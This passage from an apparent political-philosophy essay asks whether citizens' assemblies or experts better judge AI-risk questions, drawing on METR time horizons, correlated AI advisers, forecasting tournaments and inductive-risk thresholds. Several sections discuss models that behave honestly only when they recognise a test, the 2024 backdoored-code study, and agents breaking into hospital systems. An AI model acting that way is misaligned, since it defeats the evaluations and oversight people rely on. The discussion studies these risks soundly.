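Anthis and colleagues cite more relevant research. In one study, agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as a debate went on. In another, groups of interacting agents developed biases that none of them had alone. Anthis and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their own first experiment, in which agents drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had the agents divide budgets instead,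 to give them something to disagree about.

The rule for choosing statements can narrow the range of opinion even if the model is perfectly faithful. Pol.is and Community Notes favour statements that appeal to opposed groups, so they pass over a view that only one group holds, however strong that group's reasons are. If 5% of participants know of a danger that the rest have never heard of, their warning may get little support at first and never reach the final list.

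Landemore proposes several safeguards. A team of different models could debate the draft, leaving a record of the positions they took and abandoned. Researchers could use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check how it arrived at its text. Separate results for each region would stop a global average from hiding disagreement. People would correct the models' work in the later stages.

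Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Economist* found similar tendencies across the models it tested, so they may make many of the same ones. Landemore also acknowledges that a few companies would still control the models. Reporting results by region would protect a view that is common in one part of the world, but not one held by 5% of people everywhere. Human correction is the most promising safeguard, since participants can notice that a summary has left out their views. It would work best if they could see their original answers beside the draft.

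Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no fact about what the public as a whole wants apart from the methods people use to find out. On their view, a summary can be more or less reasonable, but it cannot be the one true expression of the collective will. They would therefore use AI summaries to help people see where they agree and reconsider their own views, but never to make binding decisions. Epistemic democrats can accept this, since their standard does not depend on what the public wants.

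Landemore's plan respects this limit as long as the later stages take place. But if AI advances as fast as she fears, the models' first draft may be the only one, and governments and companies could treat it as the public's answer before the public has discussed it.

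## Technical questions about AI risk and the conditions they fail to meet

According to step 3 of the shared-goals argument, inclusive deliberation and voting keep their advantage over experts on the questions that AI strategy depends on. Many of those questions are technical, and two of them can be used to check this step. Will AI systems complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2028? Does training that removes deception in tests also remove it in use?

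The answer to the eight-hour question affects how long governments have to prepare, because systems that can work alone for a whole day could do much of the research that produces better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks that people have also attempted. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes four times out of five. The question about deception matters because companies rely on tests when deciding whether to release a model. If training teaches a model to behave honestly only when it recognises a test, good results could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

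The jury theorem and Hong and Page's result support inclusive groups only if members are right more often than wrong, err independently, and recognise a better answer when they see one. The right option must also be on the agenda. A group that learns from experience must also discover its mistakes while it can still correct them, although neither theorem requires this.

### When experience misleads

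People judge new technology by their experience of older technology, which is usually sensible. But even a relevant record is weak evidence if it is short. In Karge's model of voters who learn how reliable they are, someone who starts with no idea of her ability and gets three of five practice questions right should be only about 65% confident that she is better than a coin toss. A citizen who has judged schools and roads well for years has no record of judging deception in AI systems.

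Experience with ordinary software could mislead someone judging AI safety methods. Suppose half of the fixes programmers try work, and that a good fix passes its tests 95% of the time and a bad one 10%. A fix that passes then has about a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose that half of the methods for training away deception work, while the other half teach the model to recognise tests and behave well during them. If both kinds pass 95% of the time, a pass is no evidence that a method works, and the chance that it does is still 50%. If more than half of the methods fail in this way, people who trust the tests will usually be wrong, and a larger group of them will be wrong more reliably.

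Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated a failure of this general kind in 2024. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had planted it, the experiment showed that such training can fail but not how often it does.

Past progress can mislead people about the eight-hour question too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who saw only the early gains could easily expect too much of the later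 ones.

### Everyone reads the same chart

Citizens, journalists and AI researchers mostly use one source, METR's chart, to track the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model late or not at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest (METR, 2026).

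An error in those times would affect everyone who relies on the chart, so combining many citizens' judgments would not cancel it out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the growth rate moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of three hours could be a little over one hour or almost seven. In March, METR (2026) suggested that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and found it hard to rule out any increase from 0 to 50%.

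Companies control much of the other evidence. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Outsiders who accept the estimate are largely trusting METR's judgement, so their agreement adds little evidence. Outsiders depend on companies even more for the question about deception, because a company holds its own models, its training records and most of the test results.

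In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own employees' use of AI. He argues that the length of real research tasks AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. This is a useful check on METR, but the companies chose which figures to publish.

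### Several AI advisers who agree

Citizens who don't trust a single source could put the question to several AI systems and follow the majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, examine what such a person would see, which is how the advisers split but not whether the majority is right. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side.

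In the ideal case, where equally accurate advisers judge independently, adding advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes a visible split more likely. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but they split in about 61% of cases. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, adding advisers eventually makes a split more likely than a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers.

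A split among advisers does not mean the majority is wrong, but a narrow margin is a reason for caution. The majority of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time is right in about 94% of cases overall, but in only 85% of those where they divide 8 to 6. Splits also don't show whether the advisers are reliable, because advisers who are wrong 70% of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are right 70% of the time.

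Agreement becomes less reassuring when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, with different amounts of correlation:

| Correlation in the simulation | Panels with a visible split | Panels in which all 14 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1 in 66 |

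The more strongly a panel's answers are correlated, the less its members disagree, and the less reason the person asking has to trust their agreement. She can't tell from the answers alone whether a unanimous panel is right.

These correlations are assumptions, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlated errors in real models. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the panel should have reached about 94%, and fewer than one question would be expected to defeat all nine models. All nine were wrong on 51.

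Kohli summarises this as an effective number of votes. If the errors of k advisers have an average correlation of r, the advisers provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. So if 500 members of a citizens' assembly each consulted one of these nine models and adopted its answer, their votes would represent roughly two independent opinions.

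The models in this experiment are no longer among the most capable, and short language puzzles are very different from questions about AI risk. Newer models may be more accurate, but greater accuracy alone would not make their remaining errors independent. The question about deception raises another problem, because if a training method merely hides deception, an adviser trained by that method may itself be deceptive.

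### Mistaking a worse answer for a better one

In Hong and Page's model, solvers never replace an answer with a worse one. A change to Romaniega's four-answer example shows how much depends on this assumption. The answers a, b, c and d are worth 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Solver 1 can improve a to b and c to d, and solver 2 can improve b to c, so together they always reach d.

Keep these two solvers and add a newcomer who leaves a, b and c alone but mistakes a for an improvement on d. If the group starts at a, its first six turns go like this:

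| Turn | Who moves | Answer afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solver 1 | b | 0.50 |
| 2 | Solver 2 | c | 0.75 |
| 3 | Newcomer | c | 0.75 |
| 4 | Solver 1 | d | 1.00 |
| 5 | Solver 2 | d | 1.00 |
| 6 | Newcomer | a | 0.25 |

The group is now back where it began and will repeat this cycle forever. It finds the best answer in every cycle but never settles on it. If a deadline stopped the discussion after a random turn, the answer would be worth about 0.71 on average. One mistaken comparison is therefore enough to make the group do worse than its best member, solver 1, which achieves 0.75 alone.

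The group could require a majority to approve each move, in which case solvers 1 and 2 would outvote the newcomer and stay at d. But this works only if most members can tell which answer is better. If each of the three independently picked the better answer 60% of the time, a majority would wrongly approve the move from d to a about 35% of the time.

A well-informed scientist might make the newcomer's mistake too. Suppose a model gives deceptive answers 10% of the time. One training method reduces this to 2%, both in tests and in use. Another teaches the model to recognise tests, which reduces the rate to 0.1% in tests but leaves it at 10% in use. Anyone who compared only the test results would prefer the second method.

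AI advisers may not yet be able to make such comparisons for people. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

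### Options missing from the list

Both test questions have yes-or-no answers, so the right answer is always among the options. But a vote on a decision that depends on them may leave out the best option. Suppose an assembly has to choose whether to release or withhold a model that has passed every deception test. The best policy might be to release it only for tasks in which a lie could do little harm, and to compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. If nobody has put this option on the ballot, even perfectly competent voters can't choose it.

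Diversity could help, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who thinks of the missing option, but on technical questions that person may need specialised knowledge. A bus driver might well suggest a limited release, but she is unlikely to suggest examining the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises tests unless somebody has told her that researchers try to do this.

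A group can also answer the wrong question correctly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on its November results, describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. If an assembly wants to know how soon AI could take over AI research, performance on long software tasks is only part of the answer. Researchers also have to choose what to study and recognise a promising result, and the models' useless evaluations suggest that progress on software tasks may not carry over to this work. An assembly that asked only about eight-hour software tasks might get a true answer and still be unprepared, or be alarmed too soon.

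### Mistakes nobody discovers in time

By the end of 2028, anyone will be able to compare earlier forecasts on the eight-hour question with METR's new measurements and see which were wrong. Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements had a similar advantage, because officials could count the advertisements within a year.

Deception during deployment is different because people cannot report deception they do not notice. If nobody complains, the training may have worked, or the model may be deceiving people well. If the first unmistakable failure were also a catastrophe, no group could learn from it, however diverse or well informed.

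Good average accuracy gives limited protection against irreversible mistakes. Suppose a group is right about 95% of the models it approves for release. If its errors are independent, it has about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 releases. For ordinary policies this would be a good record, since the group could correct its one or two errors. If a single mistake could be irreversible, the group would need either much higher accuracy or a way to limit the harm from each release. Condorcet's theorem doesn't address this problem because it gives every mistake the same weight.

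### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared experts with other forecasters on questions of this kind. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that the 169 participants went through four stages and that the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

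The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months and had an incentive to persuade each other, but the gap hardly narrowed.

A vote on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 would not show this dispute, because someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% would both vote no. Condorcet's theorem concerns only which answer is more likely, but people deciding how fast to develop AI need to know how likely extinction is.

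In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, these figures don't represent experts in general, but they do show how far apart informed people can be. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

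By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Both groups had given low probabilities to the progress that AI actually made:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
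| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 20% should happen one time in five, so one of these results alone would prove little. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence of a shared error, though they are not independent, because general progress in language models affected them all. Forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen by 2024 than producers achieved and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air.

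Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about the same as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. This is the clearest evidence that people without special knowledge or forecasting skill are worse at predicting such things. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, or even one that predicted no change.

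These results don't show who was right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The institute put the eight-hour question itself to a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It also asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

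| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so all three groups expected it to roughly double in eight months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. Its 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year, and was about 9% short of the experts' forecast and 11% short of the superforecasters'. METR had tested the model in March, so most participants were predicting progress that had already happened without their knowledge.

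A rise from 3.1 hours to 8 is about 1.4 doublings. That would take less than six months if the horizon doubled every four months, as METR's original chart suggested, and until autumn 2027 if it doubled only once a year. So on METR's own tasks, the answer to the eight-hour question is probably yes, and the public's median of 2037 looks much too late. Naam's figures suggest that AI may take longer to reach the same reliability in real research, but that is a different question from the one the institute asked.

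The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037, so at least half of each group would have had to vote no if asked about 2028. If the answer turns out to be yes, a majority vote in either group would have been wrong, and adding more people with similar views would only have made a wrong result more certain. The superforecasters would have been close to evenly divided.

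The groups have mostly erred in the same direction on AI. In 2022 experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and so did they and the public in 2026, at least in the short run. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. People with very different backgrounds therefore shared an error that averaging their forecasts could not remove. They may now overcorrect and expect progress to be faster than it turns out to be.

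### Whether experts meet the conditions

The conditions apply to experts too, though defenders of epistocracy might argue for relying on experts because they did better than the public. Experts have a record that others can check on the eight-hour question, and superforecasters matched it. But nobody has a long record of predictions that proved right or wrong on the question about deception, so it is hard to say who is competent to answer it.

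Experts are also unlikely to err independently, because they studied similar subjects, read the same papers and depend on the same companies for data. They do still disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Experts who make similar forecasts can also disagree in other ways. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the same institute, reports that some panellists saw the rush to build data centres as a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically. But experts who disagree about many things can still share a mistaken assumption, as they apparently did about the speed of progress in 2022.

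Making a living from AI may also influence experts' views of it. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. But self-interest is too simple an explanation of experts' views in general. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, although most of them do not work on AI, and in 2022 the AI experts were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were. Self-interest is still a good reason for caution when a company's scientists assess that company's own model.

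Experts may be better at recognising an improvement, but this varies between fields. Grim and colleagues cite research in which clinical psychologists and medical pathologists often disagreed with their own earlier judgements of the same kind of case. Experts also have no special protection from a badly chosen agenda or a failure that comes without warning. If a model hides its deception from its developers, their skill at reading test results may only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

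### Outsiders, briefings and disagreement

One reply from supporters of inclusive deliberation is that outsiders notice harms that experts overlook. A carer might discover that a chatbot calms a confused patient by telling him that his dead wife is on her way home. Developers looking for models that lie about their code might never have tested for this. Since the question is whether deception persists in use, a model's users have evidence that its developers lack. This is a good reply, but it supports collecting users' reports more directly than it supports holding a vote, and it fails for deception that users can't detect.

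Outsiders may also be quicker to question a company that judges its own product. They could insist that an independent team repeat the tests, or ask why a report has so many redactions. But they can't determine whether the company's claim is true just by noticing a conflict of interest. A company that profits from announcing that its training works may still be correct, so the sensible response is to give its claim less weight rather than to believe the opposite.

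Another reply is that a good briefing can make ordinary people competent. This is plausible for the eight-hour question. An assembly member who learned about METR's measurements and extended the trend would have used much the same method that individual experts failed to beat in 2022, without needing to understand how the models work. But all the members would depend on the same briefing. If superforecasters had briefed an assembly in 2022, they would have told it that AI had about a 2% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a diligent assembly would probably have believed them. For deception there is no long trend to extend, so a briefing could explain the dispute without showing members how to resolve it.

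Supporters can also argue that experts who disagree this much don't deserve deference. When one group puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.12%, they cannot both be well calibrated, and an outsider has no obvious way to tell which is. A government that appointed only the concerned group, or only the sceptics, would be claiming to know more than it does.

However, disagreement among experts is a better reason to combine their forecasts than to ignore them. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. Combining forecasts removed much of the error that varied between forecasters but not the error they shared. A government also can't rely on a combined forecast to decide what to do when two groups remain far apart, since a figure halfway between 20% and 0.12% might reflect nobody's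 reasoning.

### What happens to step 3

Step 3 is the claim that inclusive groups do better than feasible experts, so its defenders have to show that this holds for questions like these two. The theorems do not show this, because people's competence on these questions is doubtful and most people rely on a few shared sources. On the question about deception, they may also be unable to recognise a better answer or learn from a mistake in time.

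The theorems' conditions are enough to produce a good result but not always necessary for one, so their failure does not imply that the public does worse. Sasahara and colleagues give an example of three advisers who are each right 70% of the time and whose votes are positively correlated. Their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% if their votes were independent. When the conditions fail, the theorems do not show whether a group will do well or badly, and this is as true of a panel of experts as of a citizens' assembly.

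There is some evidence that the public does worse. The sample of educated people in 2022 was much less accurate than the experts and superforecasters, and in 2026 the public's forecast for eight-hour tasks was the furthest from the trend. But these comparisons tested individuals, not the kind of assembly that supporters of step 3 have in mind, which would spend weeks questioning METR's researchers and their critics.

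To run such a test for questions like the one about eight-hour tasks, researchers could give an assembly and an expert panel the same evidence, record both groups' probabilities for events due within a year, and compare the results. Even a clear win for the assembly would establish little about deception in use, because in 2022 success on questions with quick answers did not predict views about long-term risk. For now, there is no good reason to expect an inclusive vote to give the most accurate answer to either test question, though an expert panel might also get it wrong.

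## Dividing decisions between experts and the public

If no single group answers every question about AI well, a country can give different questions to different groups. The usual proposal is that citizens decide value questions, such as how much risk to accept, and experts decide technical ones, such as how risky a particular model is.

### Citizens choose the aims

Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, gives a detailed version of this proposal. He thinks citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims, including the trade-offs between values, and specialists work out how to achieve those aims. Citizens who chose "make AI safe and useful" as an aim would therefore also have to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety.

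His main reason is that people learn about values and their own interests in everyday life, whereas economics or computer science takes years of study. Some people think better about values than others, but Christiano (2015) points out in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that a diverse society has no public standard for identifying them, so giving them extra power would officially favour some people's interests.

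Citizens would express their aims mostly by voting for parties, which makes aims and means hard to separate. *values only voting* (2017), a critical post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, notes that Christiano considers voters too poorly informed to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist. But candidates campaign on such policies, and someone who votes for a party's aims also gets its methods. Landa and Pevnick quote the philosopher Jean Hampton's remark, "They rule and we don't", and doubt that representatives simply pursue the ends citizens choose.

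### How citizens could check the specialists

Christiano describes four ways to keep specialists faithful to citizens' aims and to good science. Suppose voters elect a party that promises to keep the risk from AI very low, and its ministers then rely on a safety test that most researchers consider worthless.

- **Solidarity:** Some researchers belong to the party because they share its aims, so other members have reason to trust their warning.
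- **Overlapping understanding:** A researcher can explain the fault to a policy analyst, who explains it to a journalist, who explains it to the public. Each of them understands part of what the last one knows.
- **Competition:** Rival parties have their own experts, who gain by exposing the mistake.
- **Sanctions:** The scientists who approved the test may lose their reputations, and the ministers may lose their jobs.

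Christiano originally thought it was enough for specialists to pursue citizens' aims, whether or not citizens knew it. In 2015 he accepted a critic's point that citizens also need reasonable confidence that specialists are doing so. He thinks the same four mechanisms can provide that confidence, because they set off "alarm bells" when a party relies on seriously deficient science, and citizens can notice these without understanding the science.

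However, this confidence is spread unevenly. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) accepts that affluent and educated people know more about politics and that politicians respond more to them. He suggests giving workers more say in running their firms, through unions or directly, and expects this would also improve their participation in politics.

Outside researchers who can't examine a company's AI model can't warn the public about its problems, so their silence is not evidence that the model is safe. Christiano's checks would therefore require companies to give access to experts they don't choose or pay.

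### Four tasks for an assembly

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 applies a similar division to citizens' assemblies on AI. It separates four tasks that people often group together as "AI governance":

| Task | Assembly's role |
|---|---|
| Stating values and acceptable risk | Decides |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | None |
| Choosing an emergency response | Sets limits in advance |
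| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | Judges afterwards |

If a company discovers that its AI agents have broken into a hospital's computers, someone has to find out within hours how they did it and whether they still have access. An assembly takes weeks or months, and its members usually lack the specialised knowledge. Telling them exactly how the agents got in could also help others repeat the attack. The post therefore leaves the diagnosis to specialists.

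Deciding whether to shut the agents down is also urgent, but it involves public authority over a private company and possibly over thousands of its customers. The post's solution is to have an assembly of citizens set limits beforehand, so that officials can act quickly within them. For example, the assembly might let officials suspend a service for 72 hours without a court's permission but forbid them to read customers' messages.

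The assembly's slowness helps in the first task because members need time to consider what society should value and how much risk to accept. The post cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while debating who should bear the burden. The fourth task completes the first, since an assembly can judge whether officials respected the norms citizens had set.

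This scheme gives assemblies work they can do without outperforming experts on technical questions. But the tasks are less separate than they appear in the table. Members reviewing the shutdown would rely on the specialists' account of the break-in, so a mistaken or self-serving diagnosis could lead them to praise officials who had acted badly. Limits set in advance may also be unsuited to an unexpected emergency. And officials would still have to judge whether the evidence of danger was strong enough to justify using their powers, which is not a purely technical judgement.

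### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

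Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, use a medical test to show how the consequences of errors could determine a threshold. The same error rates can illustrate a safety test for AI. Suppose the test gives each model a danger score, and a company withholds any model that scores above a cut-off. Safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, but the two groups' scores overlap. A false alarm means withholding a safe model, and a miss means releasing a dangerous one.

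Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous, so 1,000 models include 900 safe ones and 100 dangerous ones. Counting each false alarm as a cost of 1, the table compares a miss that costs 10 with a miss that costs 100:

| Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (lenient) | 1% | 69% | 699 | 6,909 |
| 1 (middle) | 16% | 16% | 304 | 1,744 |
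| −0.5 (strict) | 69% | 1% | 631 | 721 |

At the middle cut-off, for example, the company withholds 144 safe models and releases 16 dangerous ones. If releasing a dangerous model is 10 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the weighted total is 144 + 160, or 304, the lowest of the three cut-offs. If it is 100 times as bad, the strict cut-off is best, even though it withholds 621 safe models. If the company can choose any cut-off, it should use about 0.95 in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

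Suppose a new model scores 0.5. The company should release it if the harm from a miss is rated 10 and withhold it if the harm is rated 100. Two evaluators could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the model was "safe enough", because one was thinking of rude answers and the other of help with making a weapon. If a country left this judgement to evaluators because it sounded technical, the evaluators would also be deciding how much danger the public should accept.

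### Letting the public set the costs

One reply is that the public can decide how bad each kind of error would be, and experts can apply those judgments. This builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1956 argument that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it. In the example, a safe model is about 2.7 times as likely as a dangerous one to score 0.5. Since safe models are nine times as common, the probability that a model with this score is dangerous is about 4%.

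An evaluator could report only the probability of danger. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, withholding is better once that probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 101, or about 1%. An assembly could choose between these thresholds without knowing how the test works. Henschen (2021) claims in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that prominent defenders of Rudner's conclusion have failed to refute Jeffrey's objection.

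The reply works for the final decision, but the evaluators make other choices before they arrive at the 4%. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argues that the consequences of error matter within research too, including when scientists choose a method and describe their data. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A scientist who must record an unclear tissue sample as malignant or harmless risks an error either way. An evaluator has a similar problem when grading a chatbot's answer about poisons that is vague but might help a murderer.

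The number of prompts a test needs also depends on the failure rate its designers want to rule out. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test with 520 independent prompts has about a 0.5% chance of finding none. If it gives harmful answers to 0.1% of them, that chance is 59%. Ruling out the lower rate as firmly would take about 5,200 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a laboratory can calculate, before it runs a test, what it would be entitled to claim if the test found no harmful answers. An assembly could therefore decide which failure rate was unacceptable and let the laboratory work out how many prompts it needed.

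Evaluators could not ask an assembly about every ambiguous answer, though, so they might make a cautious assumption whenever they were unsure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which models how much an AI system could help people cause harm, warns that too much caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Evaluators can also add their own caution to what the public has already built into its threshold. Suppose an assembly sets the threshold at 1%, and evaluators whose best estimate is 0.8% report 2% to be careful. The company would have to withhold the model, even though it met the assembly's standard on the evaluators' best estimate.

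Evaluators would do better to report their best estimate and show how it changes under different assumptions. An assembly could also work backwards from a company's cut-off to the weight it implies for each kind of error, which Kaivanto and Steel call reverse engineering. If one model in ten is dangerous, a company that uses the lenient cut-off of 2.5 is acting as if releasing a dangerous model were less than half as bad as withholding a safe one. The company may have chosen the cut-off out of habit, so the calculation does not reveal its motives. But citizens could understand the implied comparison and reject it.

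Members might still struggle to say whether a miss is 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Organisers could ask a more concrete question, such as whether it is worth withholding another 477 safe models to prevent the release of 15 dangerous ones, which is the difference between the middle and strict cut-offs. The answer would still depend on what "dangerous" meant, so the public and the evaluators would have to discuss it rather than just exchange a single number.

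### Who frames the question and chooses the experts

Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, objects that citizens in Christiano's theory mostly choose between packages of aims that other people have prepared, and that how these packages are presented can change their choice. Psychologists call this a framing effect when people decide differently because the same problem is worded differently. For example, an assembly might approve a test if told that it "catches 84% of dangerous models" but reject the same test if told that it "misses 16%".

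Christiano agrees that framing can threaten the heart of democratic decision-making, though he thinks public argument between opponents can reduce opportunities for manipulation. Such argument lets each side expose the other's misleading wording, but it helps less if both sides benefit from omitting an option. In the example, organisers who offered only cost ratios up to 10 would have ruled out the strict cut-off before anyone voted. Members should therefore be able to add options and call their own witnesses.

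The choice of experts matters just as much, because the experts estimate how many models are dangerous. The calculation assumes one in ten. If the true figure is one in a hundred, the probability that a model with a score of 0.5 is dangerous falls from 4% to about 0.4%, and even an assembly that considered a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should release it. Whoever chose between experts who believed different figures would therefore in effect make the decision, even if the public had set the costs carefully.

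Christiano proposes that when experts disagree, they should act as a filter by excluding theories that have little support among them. Politicians may then legitimately act on any remaining theory, even without a good reason for preferring it. This is tolerable when respectable theories lead to similar policies. In this case it would let ministers choose the one-in-a-hundred figure if they wanted the model released and the other figure if they did not.

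Averaging the two probabilities gives about 2%, which is above the assembly's 1% threshold, so the company would withhold the model. Both estimates count equally in the average, but the higher one determines the outcome because a miss would be so harmful. Some people would call this sensible caution, while others would say it lets any group of pessimists block a release. How cautious to be when experts disagree is partly a question of values, so an assembly should settle it before anyone knows which side the rule will favour.

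### Mixed bodies and AI advisers

Experts and citizens could work on these questions together instead of passing answers back and forth. Simulations by Grim and colleagues, in which mixed teams often did best, give this approach some support. Steingrüber and Baum, who favour combining expert judgement with public input, mention that the public could identify the considerations relevant to an AI system's rules, and experts could then add missing ones or veto some.

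Letting experts add concerns to an assembly's discussion is much safer than letting them veto concerns its members raise. An engineer who points out a danger the assembly has overlooked gives its members something to consider, but one who strikes out their concerns about surveillance makes a value judgement for them. Experts may also dominate a mixed discussion without any formal power, since other members may hesitate to contradict them. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk recommends that expert bodies publish dissenting opinions alongside their advice, so that lay people can see where the experts disagree and which values their advice assumes.

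In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) suggests using language models in place of human expert advisers. In his example, several hundred elected representatives consult models about a complex problem, then deliberate and vote without the models. Human experts are scarce and often struggle to explain their work to outsiders. A model can answer at any time, combine knowledge from several fields, and explain the same point again in simpler words. A representative who didn't understand why a score of 0.5 implied a 4% risk could keep asking until she did.

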